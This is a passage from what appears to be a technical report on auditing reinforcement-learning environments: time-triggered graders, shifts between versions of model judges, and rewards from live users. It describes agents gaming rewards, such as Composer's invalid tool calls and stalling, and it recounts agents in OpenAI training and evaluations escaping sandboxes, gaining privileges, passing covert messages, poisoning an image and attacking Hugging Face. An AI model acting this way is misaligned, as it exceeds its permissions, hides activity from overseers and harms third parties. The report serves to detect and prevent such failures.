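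A 16-year jump would also have exposed the date-triggered NuGet packages. Once the clock is past the trigger date, 20 database queries have about a 99% chance of causing at least one crash. But the same jump would have missed Sharp7Extend's immediate crashes, which stop in June 2028. Because a trigger may be active for only a short period, auditors should test the planned training dates as well as a date far in the future.

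Suppose training will last 90 days and a trigger might affect any one of them. If one in five rollouts is bad on the affected day, running 14 rollouts for each simulated day gives about a 96% chance of catching a bad one and takes 1,260 rollouts in total. If only one in a hundred is bad, a 95% chance requires 299 rollouts per simulated day, or 26,910 in total.

Tests at each date should include the wrong answers and scripted cheats from the original audit. If every correct answer starts to fail, an expired certificate is a likely cause. If a wrong answer starts to pass, a person should examine the code before training begins.

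A common tool for changing the clock, libfaketime, changes the time a program receives when it asks for it. *Themis* (2026) points out that the tool does not change the timestamps the kernel writes to disk. A program could therefore see two different dates. It is safer to change the clock of a whole virtual machine, as openSUSE's developer did, and to block network access so that no outside server supplies the real date.

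### Fixing the clock and wiping the counters

The developer can instead start every training rollout at the date and time of the audit, so that a trigger set for the following month never fires. Software distributors already use this method to deal with harmless faults. GNU Guix, for example, sets the clock when it tests a Python encryption package so that an old certificate remains valid.

Counters need similar treatment. The graders in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* start from a fresh copy of the certified image, separate from the container where the agent works. Only the code repository's Git data passes between the two containers, so any run counter saved in the grader's container would reset each time.

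A fresh container does not reset a count stored elsewhere, such as in a shared database, a download cache or files that pass from one rollout to the next. The developer should list every place where data survives a rollout, then reset each one or make it read-only. If the model is supposed to find the results of earlier work, a full reset would remove part of the task, so the developer must decide which records can persist and keep the grader from using any others.

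The clock must move during a rollout, or programs that measure waiting time will stop working, so a short delay like Sharp7Extend's could still run out during a rollout. Some audit rollouts should last at least as long as the longest ones in training, and their programs should stay running as long as they would in training. Restarting the grader for each attempt also keeps a timer from accumulating time across attempts.

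A wrong date can break connections to the outside world. This has happened by accident to users of Cursor, a coding tool whose agents work in remote containers. In *Background Agent clock discrepancy preventing apt-get update*, a container's clock showed 16 August 2025, but a server's certificate was valid only from 23 August, so the connection failed. *System clock is incorrect when cloud agent install script runs* describes a container that rejected package lists because they seemed to be dated two days in the future.

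A sealed environment avoids these failures because it makes no outside connections. An environment that uses live websites usually needs the correct date, so its developer has to rely more on reading the code and on later checks.

### Making an audit look like training

Audits often differ from training in ways that a program could detect. They may use scripted answers, a special user account or a few machines that run one attempt at a time. To remove these differences, auditors should use the same machines, accounts, network settings and workload as training, and have the actual model make the attempts. They should not give the environment any label that identifies a run as an audit.

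It is hard to make an audit look exactly like real training, and Volkswagen's steering-wheel check shows that one missed detail can be enough to reveal a test. A more reliable method is to save complete records of real training rollouts and choose which ones to inspect only after they have finished, so that the program cannot recognise an audit run in advance. Before admitting an environment, a developer could get similar records by training a temporary copy of the model in it and then discarding the copy.

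Auditors can also grade a saved attempt again on another machine or with a different date. If the score changes, something outside the attempt affected the grader, though the cause may be harmless. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 archived evaluations of coding agents six times each. In 23 cases, the archived verdict differed from all six new ones. Seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine.

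A single changed score calls for investigation but does not show that anyone tampered with the grader. Stronger evidence would be a pattern, such as wrong answers that pass on every training machine and fail on every audit machine.

Auditors who can't see the code can vary the test conditions and look for unexplained changes. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for doing this with cars and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class vehicles. Auditors of a training environment could vary the date, the length of the attempt, the machine name and the number of simultaneous runs, first separately and then together.

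### Why some triggers always remain

Any finite set of tests can cover only some of the conditions that a program might meet, so two programs could give identical results on every test and differ on a case outside the set. Auditors could not use the test results to tell the two programs apart.

There are quickly too many possible cases to test. If a grader treated one particular string of 20 lower-case letters differently, there would be 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28, strings to check. Testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 600 billion years. Combinations of dates, counts and machine names add more cases.

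Reading the code is not a complete solution either. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever reach a given instruction. Auditors can still prove useful facts about particular programs, especially small ones.

A developer can make such a proof easier by limiting what the grader can read. Suppose a short grader receives only the task and a saved copy of the answer, starts from the same state each time and has no access to the clock, the network or the machine's identity. Then the date, the run count and the machine cannot affect its score. The answer could still contain a trigger, so someone has to read the rules that decide which answers pass.

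## A model judge that is updated behind the same name

A grader without network access can run tests or compare an answer with a stored one, but it can't assess whether an essay is well argued. For tasks like that, developers often use a model judge, which scores the answer using the task and a scoring guide. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the certified version contains only the judge's name, prompt and settings. The company can replace the model behind that name without any change to the environment's files.

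In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO to diagnose where an AI agent had strayed from its task. The reward was a weighted sum of nine scores, eight from fixed checks on the form of the answer and one from a judge that assessed its content. They kept the judge frozen. If a provider had replaced it with a judge that gave every answer the same score, the reward would have depended only on the answer's form.

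### What a model's name guarantees

A Gemini model name ending in "latest" moves to each new release, and Google gives two weeks' notice by email. A stable name points to one model, and Google says stable models "usually don't change", giving gemini-3.5-flash as an example. On 8 October 2026, less than five months after releasing that model, Google announced that requests for it now went to gemini-3.6-flash. Requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which was eight weeks old, went to gemini-3.8-flash. A grader that used either name would have kept receiving scores, but from a different model.

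Even a date in the name is no guarantee. In May 2025 Google pointed the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a newer version of the model.

A model's retirement is easier to notice than an update behind the same name. Google Cloud's *Model versions* says that a request for a retired model typically returns an error. This does no harm to training unless the grader records the error as a score of zero. Providers can also withdraw settings. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, along with two related settings. A developer who certified a judge at temperature zero may eventually lose that option.

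Providers make some changes without announcing them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) at ten providers every hour for more than four months. The team sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next words or word fragments. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the team looked for sudden large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The team could not confirm individual changes, and a jump can come from new hardware as well as a new model.

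The average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one change during a 90-day training run, although rates varied widely between providers. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, so an open model is no more stable than a closed one if somebody else runs it.

Concern about such changes goes back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4's behaviour in March and June of that year. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly identified as different versions.

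### Five version changes, measured

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model marked every essay three times with the same instructions. The 12 models included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Change of judge | Average change in score | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
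| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | no clear change |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. The newer judges were not consistently harsher, and two of them agreed less with the human marks. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider also blocked Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model before it had marked the English essays.

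In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) found an even bigger change among newer models judging papers under review at a machine-learning conference. On a sample of 24 papers, minus a few exclusions, Claude Opus 4.6 put 82% on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, put 12% there. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points. Rerunning either version on the smaller sample moved only one paper to the other side. Telling both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted did not narrow the gap, which was then 79 points.

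The versions in both studies had different names, so a user would have had to choose the newer one. If the older version's name were redirected to the newer version, an environment using that name would undergo the same change without its developer doing anything.

### What a changed score does in GRPO

Suppose a judge scores four answers to the same task 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. If a new version adds 0.1 to every score, the average rises to 0.6 but the four advantages stay the same, so training is unaffected.

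Suppose the new version favours length and the worst answer is the longest. That answer's score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the other three scores don't change.

| Answer | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (longest) | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.7 | +0.51 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −1.52 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.6 | −0.17 |
| D | 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.8 | +1.18 |

Training used to discourage answer A and now reinforces it. It now discourages answer C, which it used to reinforce, because the group's average rose above C's unchanged score.

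A uniform shift is harmless only if one version scores the whole group. If the judge switched versions halfway through and only A and B got the extra 0.3, they would score 0.5 and 0.7, which would put B above C.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open-weight judges on proposals for machine-learning research. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and this shift was mostly uniform across proposals. GRPO would cancel the uniform part of the shift, but not the smaller changes in ranking that came with it.

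The newer Gemma graded weak proposals more harshly than its predecessor did and strong ones more leniently, and it ranked many of them differently. This was partly an improvement, because it was better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. But a training run that switched to it midway would be using a grader that nobody had audited in that environment.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote specific comments on each one, so a reviewer who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. If each answer independently had a 93% chance of that score, all eight answers in a group would tie about 56% of the time, and the model being trained would learn nothing from them. Groups with a single odd score would be worse, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. One answer that differs from seven identical ones gets an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65,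 however small the difference, so random noise in the judge's scores would produce a large update.

### When the score has a pass mark

In environments that turn the judge's score into a pass or a fail, even a uniform shift in scores can change the advantages. With a pass mark of 0.5, the four original answers earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. After the new version adds 0.1 to each score, answer B reaches 0.5 and passes, and its advantage rises from −1 to +0.58.

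Zhang and Yang measured this effect when they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, which was stricter. The two versions' scores put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff. Adjusting the new scores to match the old ones on a small reference set reduced that share to 19%.

Such adjustments mostly correct shifts in the average score, which GRPO already cancels when there is no pass mark. They do little to correct changes in rankings. For both Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion between old and new scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. A developer who finds that a new judge ranks answers differently should therefore return to the old judge or audit the environment again with the new one.

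### Keeping the judge the same

The most reliable remedy is for the developer to store the judge's weights and run them on its own machines. It can hash the weights and include them in the certified version, along with the software that runs them. This limits the choice of judge to open models and the developer's own.

If the judge has to stay with a provider, the developer should request a dated version and check which model replied. A post in Google's developer forum, *Inconsistent Model Name*, explains that the data returned with each response identifies the specific model behind a "latest" name. The grader can store that identifier with every score and stop if it changes. This would catch a provider openly pointing the name to a different model, but not a change the provider makes without altering the identifier.

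The prompt and settings also need to stay fixed. When Guo replaced the long system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) with a single line, Opus 4.6's accept share fell from 82% to 57%, but none of Opus 5.5's ratings changed. Sunkavalli found that rewording the English scoring guide considerably changed which judges were harshest, while rewording the Portuguese one made little difference. Setting the temperature to zero moved no judge's average by more than 9 points in 1,000, but it made repeated scores of the same essay more consistent.

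### Re-scoring a fixed set of answers

The developer can check whether a judge has changed by having it rescore a fixed set of answers on a schedule. The average score in training can't show this, because it should rise as the model improves. The fixed answers stay the same, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge or the way the grader calls it.

Suppose a judge scores from 0 to 1 with a pass mark of 0.5. Before training, the developer has it score six answers several times and finds that repeated scores of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057. For the average of six differences, it is 0.057/√6, or about 0.023. The developer sets the tolerance at three standard deviations, so no answer may move by more than 0.17 and the average may not move by more than 0.07. On day 10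 of training, the check gives these results:

| Stored answer | Score at audit | Score on day 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Correct, long | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Partly correct, short | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Partly correct, long | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Wrong, short | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, long | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 |

The average has risen by only 0.025, so a check on the average alone would have passed. But the score for the long wrong answer has risen by 0.40, far beyond the tolerance, and now reaches the pass mark. The other changes are each within tolerance but follow the same pattern, with all three long answers gaining and all three short ones losing.

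The developer should pause training and score the six answers again before concluding that the judge has changed. Six comparisons a day for 90 days makes 540, and about 1.5 of them would exceed three standard deviations by chance alone. If the result repeats, the developer should go back to a copy of the model saved before the last clean check.

Without such care, repeated checks can raise many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common method that tests for a change after every new score and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated cases where nothing had changed.

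Li's alternative keeps two running totals, one for a judge that becomes harsher and one for a judge that becomes more lenient. Both start at 1 and tend to grow only if the judge's scores move away from stored human ones. While the judge stays the same, the chance that a given total ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. Raising an alarm when either total reaches 40 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, however often the developer checks. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs.

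A real set should be larger than six. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 re-scored essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with at least 86% probability. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100. The change between versions varied across essays with a standard deviation of at least 47 points, so the average of 20 essays is uncertain by at least 10 points, which makes a 19-point shift hard to distinguish from chance.

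How often two judges disagree also depends on which answers they grade. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about whether a proposal met the pass mark in 12.5% of cases on Zhang and Yang's 48 reference proposals, compared with 33% in the wider collection. The model being trained may also start to write answers unlike any in the original set, so the developer can add recent answers while keeping the old ones for comparison.

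Before deliberately adopting a new judge, a developer can use Zhang and Yang's more thorough test, which takes about 200 requests. A judge fails if it gives more than half of the answers the same score or barely separates good answers from flawed ones. The test then checks whether the old and new judges' rankings differ more than those from two runs of the same judge, and whether more than 10% of answers switch between passing and failing. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention, so a training team should adjust them to its task.

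Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter test is a useful addition because hourly checks cost only about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It requires a provider that returns probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. Neither test shows whether the scores have changed, so the fixed set should be re-scored immediately after an alarm.

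### Rewards from live users

A developer can't freeze rewards that come from people using the model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on such rewards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gives users the current model, collects billions of tokens of their interactions and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version on a set of evaluations and releases it to users if there is no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

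In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the method made the model's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced users' dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. A/B tests give two versions to different users over the same period, so a change in who is using the product affects both versions alike.

Composer also learned to exploit two faults in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a low score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less often, and changed the reward.

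An audit can certify the code that turns users' actions into a reward, though not what users will do next month. Auditors can run saved interactions through that code and confirm that it gives the expected rewards. A scripted attempt with a broken tool call would have exposed the first fault before training. To catch the second, the developer could set limits in advance on measures such as the share of requests that lead to an edit, and block any new version that exceeds them in either direction. The developer could also require every version to pass the same evaluations. The same approach works for rewards based on live results, such as whether a forecast comes true, if the developer stores each result with its source and time.

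Jackson and colleagues argue that users are harder to fool than a simulated environment because they have real work to do. This is plausible for code that has to run, but less convincing where users may prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards. The new model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes that the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had limited this behaviour.

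OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had generally looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Three days after completing the rollout, OpenAI began withdrawing the update, which was possible because it still had the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

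## A package server that agents turned into a message board: OpenAI, 2026

A model can also change its own training environment. In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another on a server meant only to supply software packages. Agents that found the notes no longer worked alone, although nobody had edited the tasks or the graders. OpenAI cleared the server in early July. Two days later, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running on a model that had trained while the old message board existed set up a new one. Hundreds of agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

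The May notes come from training runs, in which scores change the model, while the July board comes from evaluations, which only measure it. Some accounts confuse training with evaluation. For example, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after its early July repairs, but OpenAI's technical report says that cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

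### Many containers, one server

OpenAI ran each training and evaluation rollout in its own container. Many containers had no direct internet access. Agents fetched software packages from an internal mirror, so the containers didn't need to connect to public indexes like PyPI. OpenAI hosted the mirror, which was a copy of JFrog's package server, Artifactory. The server could reach the internet to download packages. Many containers logged in to it with the same credential, which let them upload files as well as download them.

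On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its container could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but left a file on the server in the process.

On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own requests and replies. The shared credential let them do this without breaking into anything.

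Agents used the board to ask for files. By 26 May, some had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes.

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to this timeline, OpenAI started training a second experimental model on 11 June, which could read what earlier models had left. OpenAI confirms in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it began training several research models in May and June, and that one of them drove most of the activity in July.

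Agents may have written to the server before they used it as a message board. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report gives 20 April as the date an agent first wrote a file to the server, but does not specify whether that agent was in training or under evaluation.

### Why a check of one container finds nothing

The package server was meant to supply D, the installed dependencies, in the formula for an environment's behaviour. Once agents could leave notes on it, it also supplied W, content fetched from outside. C stayed the same, and an auditor who compared a container image's hashes from April and June could have found that they matched.

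The sampling formula from the first section fails here too, because it assumes that rollouts are independent. Suppose that in one rollout in 10,000, an agent leaves a note that others can use. An audit of 200 rollouts has about a 2% chance of including such a rollout. In a training run of 100,000 rollouts, agents would leave notes in about ten, and the first note would appear, on average, at rollout 10,000. Any agent that looked at the server in a later rollout would start in conditions that the auditors had never seen.

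This case resembles the grader that changes at run 10,000, except that nobody wrote a trigger. An auditor reading the environment's code would therefore find no instruction to wait, and would have to notice that separate rollouts could write to and read from the same place.

Starting each rollout in a fresh container doesn't remove the agents' notes, because they are stored on the package server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July evaluations for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. It found that when a container reset, its agent returned to an earlier state and lost its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. As the investigators understood it, the server was also not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents could see which packages others were fetching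 even before anyone had left a message.

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated system in which the agents ran. A test that checks that a container cannot reach the internet could pass even if two containers could still exchange files.

A better test uses two containers that are supposed to be isolated from each other. The first tries to leave a harmless marker on every service it can reach. The auditors then delete it, start the second for a different task, and have it search for the marker. If it finds the marker, earlier rollouts can affect later ones. The auditors should also run both containers at once, since agents may pass messages that disappear when a rollout ends.

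In *What Happened*, the commentator thezvi argues that the agents should never have had write access. That is right, but removing it is harder than changing a setting, because agents on the July board put messages in the names of folders in the server's cache using only the permissions they needed to install packages. A server that keeps copies of what its users request can record something about each request, even if its administrators think those users can only read. The marker test is useful because it checks what users can actually do.

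### Tasks that nobody could finish

The agents that left the notes of 8 and 12 May could not finish their tasks as intended. One couldn't open web links it needed, and the other needed a file that somebody had left out. A task can become impossible in the same way long after it has passed an audit, if a live website closes or a package disappears.

An impossible task that every attempt fails mostly wastes computing time. But suppose one of eight agents gets the missing file through an unauthorised route and passes. Under GRPO, that attempt has an advantage of about +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the seven others have about −0.38 each. If some of the seven stopped and honestly reported that the file was missing, training would discourage that too.

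OpenAI found real cases in which training rewarded unintended methods. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got access to the hidden original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, although the site had no way to set one. It gained extra privileges on its machine and changed the time directly.

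OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the July model. It was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

The clearest numbers come from the July evaluation. ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, tests whether a model can make use of a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before:

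(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This doesn't prove that agents turned to the board only because their tasks were impossible. Agents also work longer on tasks they don't solve, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Not every unsolved task was impossible, but many probably were, since ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw can't be used to attack 30–40% of the target programs.

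That estimate is higher than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. This may be because OpenAI's grader checked only whether the agent had found a secret string called a flag, not how the agent had found it. Agents could therefore pass an impossible task by getting the flag another way. Many had worked out their flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would check their method, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this search was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face.

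OpenAI is now expanding the use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OSWorld already grades its deliberately impossible tasks this way, but the May tasks were impossible by accident, so nobody had labelled them. If a grader rewarded every claim that a task was broken, a model could learn to give up on hard tasks, so the grader needs evidence, such as a log showing that the file was missing.

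### The board comes back

Heavy agent activity overloaded the package server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and switched to a rebuilt one on 6 July. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaws and limited the requests agents could make. The rebuild cleared the old messages as a side effect.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, but another succeeded about 35 hours later. A certification of the repair based on those three failures would have been out of date in less than two days.

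Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up the message board that most of them would use. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands in the evaluations. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not study the training runs, so their figures do not measure the size of the May board.

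The internal model had trained while agents could use the May board and reach the internet through the server. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made a message board a more obvious idea in July. It believes the habit began with a legitimate tool that lets agents work together on some tasks. An agent would leave a note somewhere, often as a reminder to itself, and others would find it and realise they could use the same place to communicate.

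The review of the model's reasoning supports part of this explanation. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. However, OpenAI does not report a comparison with a similar model trained without access to the board, and agents had invented a board in May without an earlier one to learn from. Training on altered conditions plausibly contributed to the July board, but how much is unknown.

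The agents also tried to change the environment directly. During the July evaluations, one workload got the server to store an agent-made image under the name of a trusted benchmark image. Any container that later requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' image instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Requesting the trusted image by its digest, as in the defence against poisoned package updates, should have revealed a mismatch and caused the agents' image to be refused.

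### State left over from an earlier episode

Shared state usually causes a more ordinary problem. An episode, or rollout, changes a database or a file, and the reset afterwards doesn't undo the change. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments*, Auriel W, an engineer who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, lists incomplete resets among the common faults in environments. She explains that the model is then rewarded or punished for things it did not do in the current episode.

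Suppose the task is to book a meeting with Ana on Tuesday at three. One agent books it correctly, but the reset leaves the booking in the calendar. If the grader checks only that the meeting exists, the next agent passes without doing anything. If the grader requires exactly one such meeting, an agent that follows the instruction creates a duplicate and fails.

A related fault is a stale cache, where the environment keeps showing old data after something has changed. Auriel W describes a simulated sales system that, when busy, returns records from several minutes earlier. An agent that makes a sensible decision based on an old record loses reward, so it learns to avoid the correct procedure and send marketing emails instead. An auditor who tests one attempt at a time might never see the fault, because it occurs only under load.

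Some simple checks can find leftover state before training:

- After a reset, hash the databases and files and compare them with the certified starting state.
- Run the grader on an attempt that does nothing. Unless doing nothing is the right answer, a pass means that the grader is too lenient or that something from an earlier attempt remains.
- Run the same scripted attempts in a different order and compare their scores.
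- Repeat these checks with as many simultaneous attempts as training will use.

Auriel W recommends marking bad episodes and excluding them before they affect the model, and treats a failure rate above 5% as a sign that the environment needs fixing. Exclusion works for a booking that affects one later attempt, but it is much harder once notes have spread through a shared server, because the developer has to work out which later rollouts read them.

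The checks also have to cover services outside the container. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running a different internal model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the package server. They used these to regain administrator access. Resetting either model's containers would not have removed the keys and code.

### Warnings that did not stop the runs

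OpenAI had several chances to find the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the server went down a week later.

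Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The managers who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or understand why the communication mattered. They therefore treated the outage as a server break-in and fixed the flaws they had found, without asking what the agents had been using the server for or what the models had learned from it.

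Somebody saw the board about two weeks after the first request appeared on it. An exposure window normally ends when somebody detects the change, but the board stayed open for roughly another 40 days. During that time, OpenAI started training the model that later set up the July board. Detecting a change protects the model only if the person who sees it can stop the run or quickly reach someone who will.

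OpenAI has since changed its rules to account for this. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

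### Repairs, and what got past them

OpenAI's repairs became stricter over the following months. The table compares each round with the gaps that agents later found.

| Repair | Gap found afterwards or in testing |
|---|---|
| 5–6 July: shared credential removed, known flaws blocked, server rebuilt | agents had a new message board and internet access by 8 July |
| From 20 July: outbound network access denied by default, package server withdrawn, stronger virtual machines required | on 20 September an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot |
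| Announced 23 October: frontier training moved to an offline copy of the web | in OpenAI's tests, agents passed messages between isolated machines |

The July withdrawal removed the particular service that agents had used, in both evaluations and training. OpenAI also stopped training the internal model and its derivatives on 25 July. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the company then paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the pause ended.

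In September, as in May, an agent could not make progress on an ordinary training task with the tools it had, so it looked for others. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) reports that a research model had to identify a person from clues in a blog. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering, which nobody had asked it to test, and contacted a chatbot on the internet.

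A month later, Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. They instead practise browsing and searching in an offline imitation of the web. The imitation also avoids the changes in live websites that made OSWorld's tasks unreliable, but it doesn't by itself isolate agents from one another.

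OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The test agents found ways out of virtual machines, routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. In one experiment, they had no network connection and no writable shared files, but exchanged messages through hardware their machines shared.

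These results show what agents can do when asked, and are weaker evidence of what they would do unprompted. 机器之心 notes that most of the communication tests told agents which kind of channel to try or gave them a way to encode the messages. Most of the channels were also slow and hard to use. A developer may reasonably accept a very slow channel between two short tasks but refuse one that could carry an answer of a few characters to thousands of rollouts.

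### Testing isolation again and again

In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "no rollout can read what another has written". According to the report, an invariant might stop holding because people make mistakes, several small changes combine over days or weeks, or an engineer alters a system without realising that it affects security. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own agents to try to break these conditions.

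For a training environment, each condition can become an automatic pass-or-fail test. One test container tries to reach an outside address that the developer controls, another searches for a marker left by an earlier rollout, and a third tries to write to a service that should be read-only. Like audits, the tests should run under the same conditions as training, because a separate test system might still have the old configuration after someone changes the real one.

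A failed test should stop new rollouts automatically. The developer also needs to know when each test last passed, because rollouts since then may have run under altered conditions and the model may have learned from them. Clearing the server, as OpenAI did on 6 July, removes the notes but leaves the model's weights unchanged. To undo the training as well, the developer has to go back to a copy of the model saved before the environment changed.

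Isolation can also fail without any change to the configuration, because a more capable model may escape a sandbox that held its predecessor a few months earlier. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests with an attacker at least as capable as the model now in training.

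## Audits repeated during training: MiMo-V2.6 and Avalon-M1

A more capable model may get past a grader as well as escape a sandbox. An audit shows only that the grader withstood the attackers who tried it during the audit. Training then produces a stronger model and rewards it whenever it gets past the grader. The audit can therefore go out of date even if no file, package, website or judge changes.

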